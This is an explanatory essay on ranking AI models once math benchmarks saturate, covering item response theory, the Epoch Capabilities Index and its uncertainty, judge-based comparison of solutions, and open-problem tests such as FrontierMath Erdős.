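Testing experts developed item response theory to compare students who had sat different exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who got what right. The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find flawed questions, is the simplest version. A common extension adds a slope:

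P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. In the Rasch model, α is 1.

Suppose α is 1 and two models are one unit of ability apart. On a hard question, the weaker model might have a 40% chance of success and the stronger one 64%. The stronger model is 1.6 times as likely to get it right, so a right answer is useful evidence of greater ability. On an easy question, the chances might be 98% and 99.3%, and a right answer is almost no evidence. A wrong answer to the easy question would be better evidence, because the weaker model gives one nearly three times as often. But wrong answers to easy questions are rare, and many come from bad answer keys or grading errors, so a ranking based on a saturated test depends mostly on the test's least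 reliable results.

The standard error of the estimated ability is

1 / √(Σ α²p(1 − p))

where the sum runs over the questions and p is the model's chance of getting each one right. The table uses this formula, with α = 1, for two imaginary tests of 100 questions. On the uniform test, every question has difficulty 0. On the mixed test, the difficulties are spread evenly from −5 to 5.

| Ability | Score on uniform test | Standard error of ability | Score on mixed test | Standard error of ability |
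|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 70% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 87% | 0.37 |

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same trade-off. Questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely, but only over a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widens the range but reduces precision. The only way to improve precision everywhere is to add questions.

### Putting 41 tests on one scale

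Few math tests have questions as varied as the imaginary mixed test, but a collection of easy and hard tests can do the same job. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded. It applies the logistic formula to whole tests instead of single questions:

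expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the test's difficulty and slope.

Tests can share a scale because some models have taken more than one of them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. The log-odds of these scores are 1.27 and −1.45, so if both tests have a slope of 1, FrontierMath is 2.72 units harder. If a new model takes only FrontierMath and scores 50%, it is 1.45 units more capable than GPT-5 mini, and the formula predicts a score of 94% on the mock AIME.

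Benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with model capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

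The index also assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%, which partly offsets the flatter curve there. If scores on a test with ARC-AGI's slope typically vary by 5 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, a single score of 50% estimates a model's capability to within about 1 ECI point. The margin grows to about 2.2 points for a score of 95% and 4.8 points for a score of 99%.

Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalization. An index of this kind therefore needs a steady supply of unsaturated tests, because it can't rank models that have saturated all the existing ones.

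The formula also does not account for flawed questions. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a model that solved every problem but scored 95% because of errors in the answer key would be rated only 14 points above the test's difficulty, and a much weaker model could be rated almost as high.

### How precise is the index?

These are the general ECI values of the top four models in Epoch AI's summer 2026 data. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Given the method's assumptions, each model's ECI has a 90% probability of lying inside its interval.

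| Model | General ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

All four lie within 1.4 points of one another, and each interval is about 6 points wide, so their order could easily be wrong. The best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so the width of an interval equals about five months of progress. The index can show that this year's best model is better than last year's, but usually not which of two models released within a few months of each other is ahead.

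In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, that lead would mean Astra scores about 60% when Fable 5.1 scores 50%, or 98% when Fable 5.1 scores 97%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists Astra's math index as 170 but gives no interval. If the interval is as wide as those in the table, the index is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The interval is probably wider, because the math index uses fewer tests.

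The math index, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its math scores alone. A model with a math index of 170 does as well on math tests as expected of a model with a general index of 170. Epoch AI calculates the 90% interval by resampling the model's math results. A model can get a math index from only two tests, and resampling two results can produce only three different sets (the first twice, the second twice, or one of each), so the interval for a model with two results is very crude.

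The method also ties the overall growth of the math index to that of the general index, so it can show which model is ahead in math, but not whether models are improving faster in math than in other subjects.

The size of the gaps also depends on the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine what a point means. This is a good reason not to call one model "4% more capable" than another, but it matters less for ranking, since stretching the scale wouldn't change the order.

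### Does one ability explain all the scores?

Like a chess rating, the index assumes that a single number describes each model's capability. If this were strictly true, a model's math and software indexes would differ only by chance. Astra's math index was 170 and its software index was 164. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, in most generations, Anthropic's models did better on software and worse on math than their general index implied. The math gap may be closing, since the math indexes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general indexes.

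*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the single ability with four. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the calculation far better than a one-ability version. But it also included human test-takers, who find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the improvement must therefore come from separating people from models, which doesn't help in choosing between two models.

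FrontierMath was grouped with chemistry and biology tests under an ability the post calls "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning", so none of the four abilities was specific to math. The grouping is uncertain because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test had a score, and repeated calculations produced the same four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last.

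The math index is better for questions about math, although it is less precise. Both indexes require little new testing because most of the scores already exist. Any faults in those scores also affect the indexes, and Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, making their models look more capable than they are.

### Comparing correct solutions

Two models can solve the same problem, one with a short, direct argument and the other after several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested whether such differences can predict how well models do on harder questions.

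The researchers simulated saturation with past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and used the models available in one half-year as references for those released in the next. A question counted as "saturated" if the three best reference models all solved it. The researchers used item response theory to measure each new model's true ability on the remaining, harder questions. The prediction method saw only correct solutions to the saturated questions, so it couldn't use accuracy to estimate ability.

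The most successful method had a judge model compare two solutions at a time. The researchers used reference models of known ability to convert these comparisons into a predicted ability for each new model. Across 16 models and four domains, the method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that predicted the reference models' average ability for every new model.

Squaring the errors exaggerates the improvement. The typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability, or 2.3-fold. The baseline is also easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. A forecaster who assumed that the recent trend would continue might do much better without reading any solutions.

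| Domain | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, comparing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Math | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

Only the improvements in coding and cybersecurity were statistically significant. In math the squared error fell by about two thirds, which may be a real improvement, but 16 models are too few to confirm it. The researchers also tried the method on earlier periods, and in math it failed to beat the baseline in three of the five (early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026). The math average in the table covers late 2025 and early 2026, so the improvement seems to have come from late 2025.

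The most worrying failure came in early 2025, when reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, entered the comparison. The judge had only older models as references and underestimated the new ones by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 0.24 on the three ordinary models of that period and 6.20 on the five reasoning models. Hiding the long working from the judge reduced the error on the reasoning models to 3.37, which was still far too high. This makes the method least reliable when a new kind of model appears, which is when people most want to know how good the model is.

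Another obstacle is that companies often hide their models' reasoning, which made up over 90% of the math transcripts. The researchers tested the method on six company models with the reasoning hidden, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat the baseline on all six. But that test covered only coding, so there is still little evidence that comparing solutions can rank the leading companies' models in math.

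### Problems that nobody had solved

If every model solves the existing problems, a tester can use problems that no mathematician has solved. For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems. A person who settled any of the 68 could expect to publish the result in a leading journal.

At launch, with $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. The McNemar test gives p = 2/2² = 0.5 for two against none, so this result can't show that Astra is better than any one of the others. If all five models were equally good and two of their 340 attempts succeeded, both successes would come from the same model about a fifth of the time.

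Scores near 0% hide differences between models just as scores near 100% do, because p(1 − p) is the same at 3% as at 97%. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at zero even though they are about 5 points apart on the general ECI.

A model may miss a question on a saturated test because the answer key is wrong, whereas in FrontierMath Erdős a program checks every step of the proof, so a success is almost certainly real. Astra's two solutions are weak evidence about the ranking but very strong evidence that it can solve some open problems. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model might find a proof and then run out of money while turning it into code.

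Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also report further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

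Astra's official score comes from Problems 74 and 126. It solved both every time, so a repeat of the official run would probably include them. The score also depends on the budget. Astra was still unreleased during the official run, and the testing software charged it at another model's prices, which were about half its real ones. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget, and it disproved the conjecture in Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that solution. If the limit had been $500, Astra would have scored 4.4% instead of 2.9%.

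The official run cost roughly $20,000 per model, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. A tester would need at least 250 problems to have an 80% chance of telling a model that solves 3% of them from one that solves 6%, even if the better model solved everything the weaker one did. At $300 per problem, that would cost about $75,000 per model.

The problems are also being solved fairly quickly. By 29 October 2026, eight weeks after the launch, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The 17 include outside work and attempts with larger budgets, so they aren't any one model's score, but they suggest that scores on the test won't stay near zero for long.

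Published solutions will end up in the training data of later models. As of that date, none of the models Epoch AI had evaluated had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so none could have learned the solutions. For newer models, Epoch AI can remove the problems solved before their training ended and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but removes the easiest problems, which are most likely to separate the models. If it removed all 17 solved problems, only 51 would be left, and Astra's launch score would fall to zero.

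### Open problems with answers a program can check

Other tests of open problems do not require formal proofs. Each of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems is solved by finding a specific object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. HorizonMath has 101 problems and works similarly.

Adamczewski and Bloom, whose own benchmark competes with these, point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and don't fit this format. The object a problem asks for may also not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the required kind, which puts the ceiling between 60% and 90%. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model can disprove a false conjecture, so false conjectures don't lower the ceiling.

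The checking programs can fail too. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. HorizonMath sometimes accepts a formula because it matches a number to many digits, and its developers say such answers are best treated as conjectures until they are proved.

OEIS Open is larger, with 492 conjectures about number sequences. Nobody knows how important most of them are, which is a drawback for anyone interested in mathematical progress but matters much less for ranking models. A large set that includes easier problems can separate models that all score zero on Bloom's list.

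### What to give up

Reasoning tests usually consist of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can solve within hours. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this design was obsolete and advised giving up at least one of these features.

Adding pictures takes the least work of any change. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the instructions each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%. Burnham thinks one person can still make a useful test of this kind in a week. Grading stays easy and the test can have many questions, so the chance error can be small. But a model may fail because it misread the picture, and then the result is weak evidence about its math ability.

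Longer tasks measure whether a model can keep complicated work on track, and Burnham suggests card games and large software projects. Each task takes more time and money, so a test usually has fewer of them. Length alone may not keep a test difficult for long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test that requires models to keep track of a great deal of text, where earlier scores had been below 40%.

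A benchmark can test proofs if it gives up easy grading, but then people have to read them. Burnham suggests using judging that already exists, as when the official judges marked AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems could also enter their work for prizes or submit it to journals. Such judging is slow, as First Proof found, and must be repeated for each new system.

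Tasks beyond human ability include open problems and optimisation problems. In an optimisation problem, a program measures how good a solution is, and a better one may always be possible. Optimisation problems seem especially promising for ranking models because two models that both find a valid solution can still get different scores, so each task provides more information than a right or wrong answer. Scores still vary randomly between runs, and a tester has to repeat the tasks to measure that variation.

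The next table compares several math tests on a common scale, with one attempt per question. The standard error is in log-odds, where the difference between 50% and 73% is one unit. This standard error is only approximate for small tests with extreme scores, and it does not account for flawed questions or grading errors.

| Test | Questions | Example score | Standard error, in log-odds | Main cost |
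|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 99% | 0.4 | already exists |
| AIME | 30 | 97% | 1.0 | contest organisers write it |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 98% | 1.0 | specialists write the problems |
| First Proof | 10 | 70% | 0.7 | expert referees |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 3% | 0.7 | about $20,000 per model |
| ArXivMath | about 40 | 80% | 0.4 | $100 and a day's work per edition |

ArXivMath, MathArena's test based on new research papers, has all four features Burnham listed, since it is text-only and easy to grade, and experts have already solved the problems. At a score of 80%, it is about as precise as MATH-500 with fewer than a tenth of the questions, and it is much cheaper than FrontierMath Erdős. This older kind of benchmark can therefore still work if somebody keeps writing harder questions. It will stop working if models learn to answer nearly everything mathematicians have just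 published.
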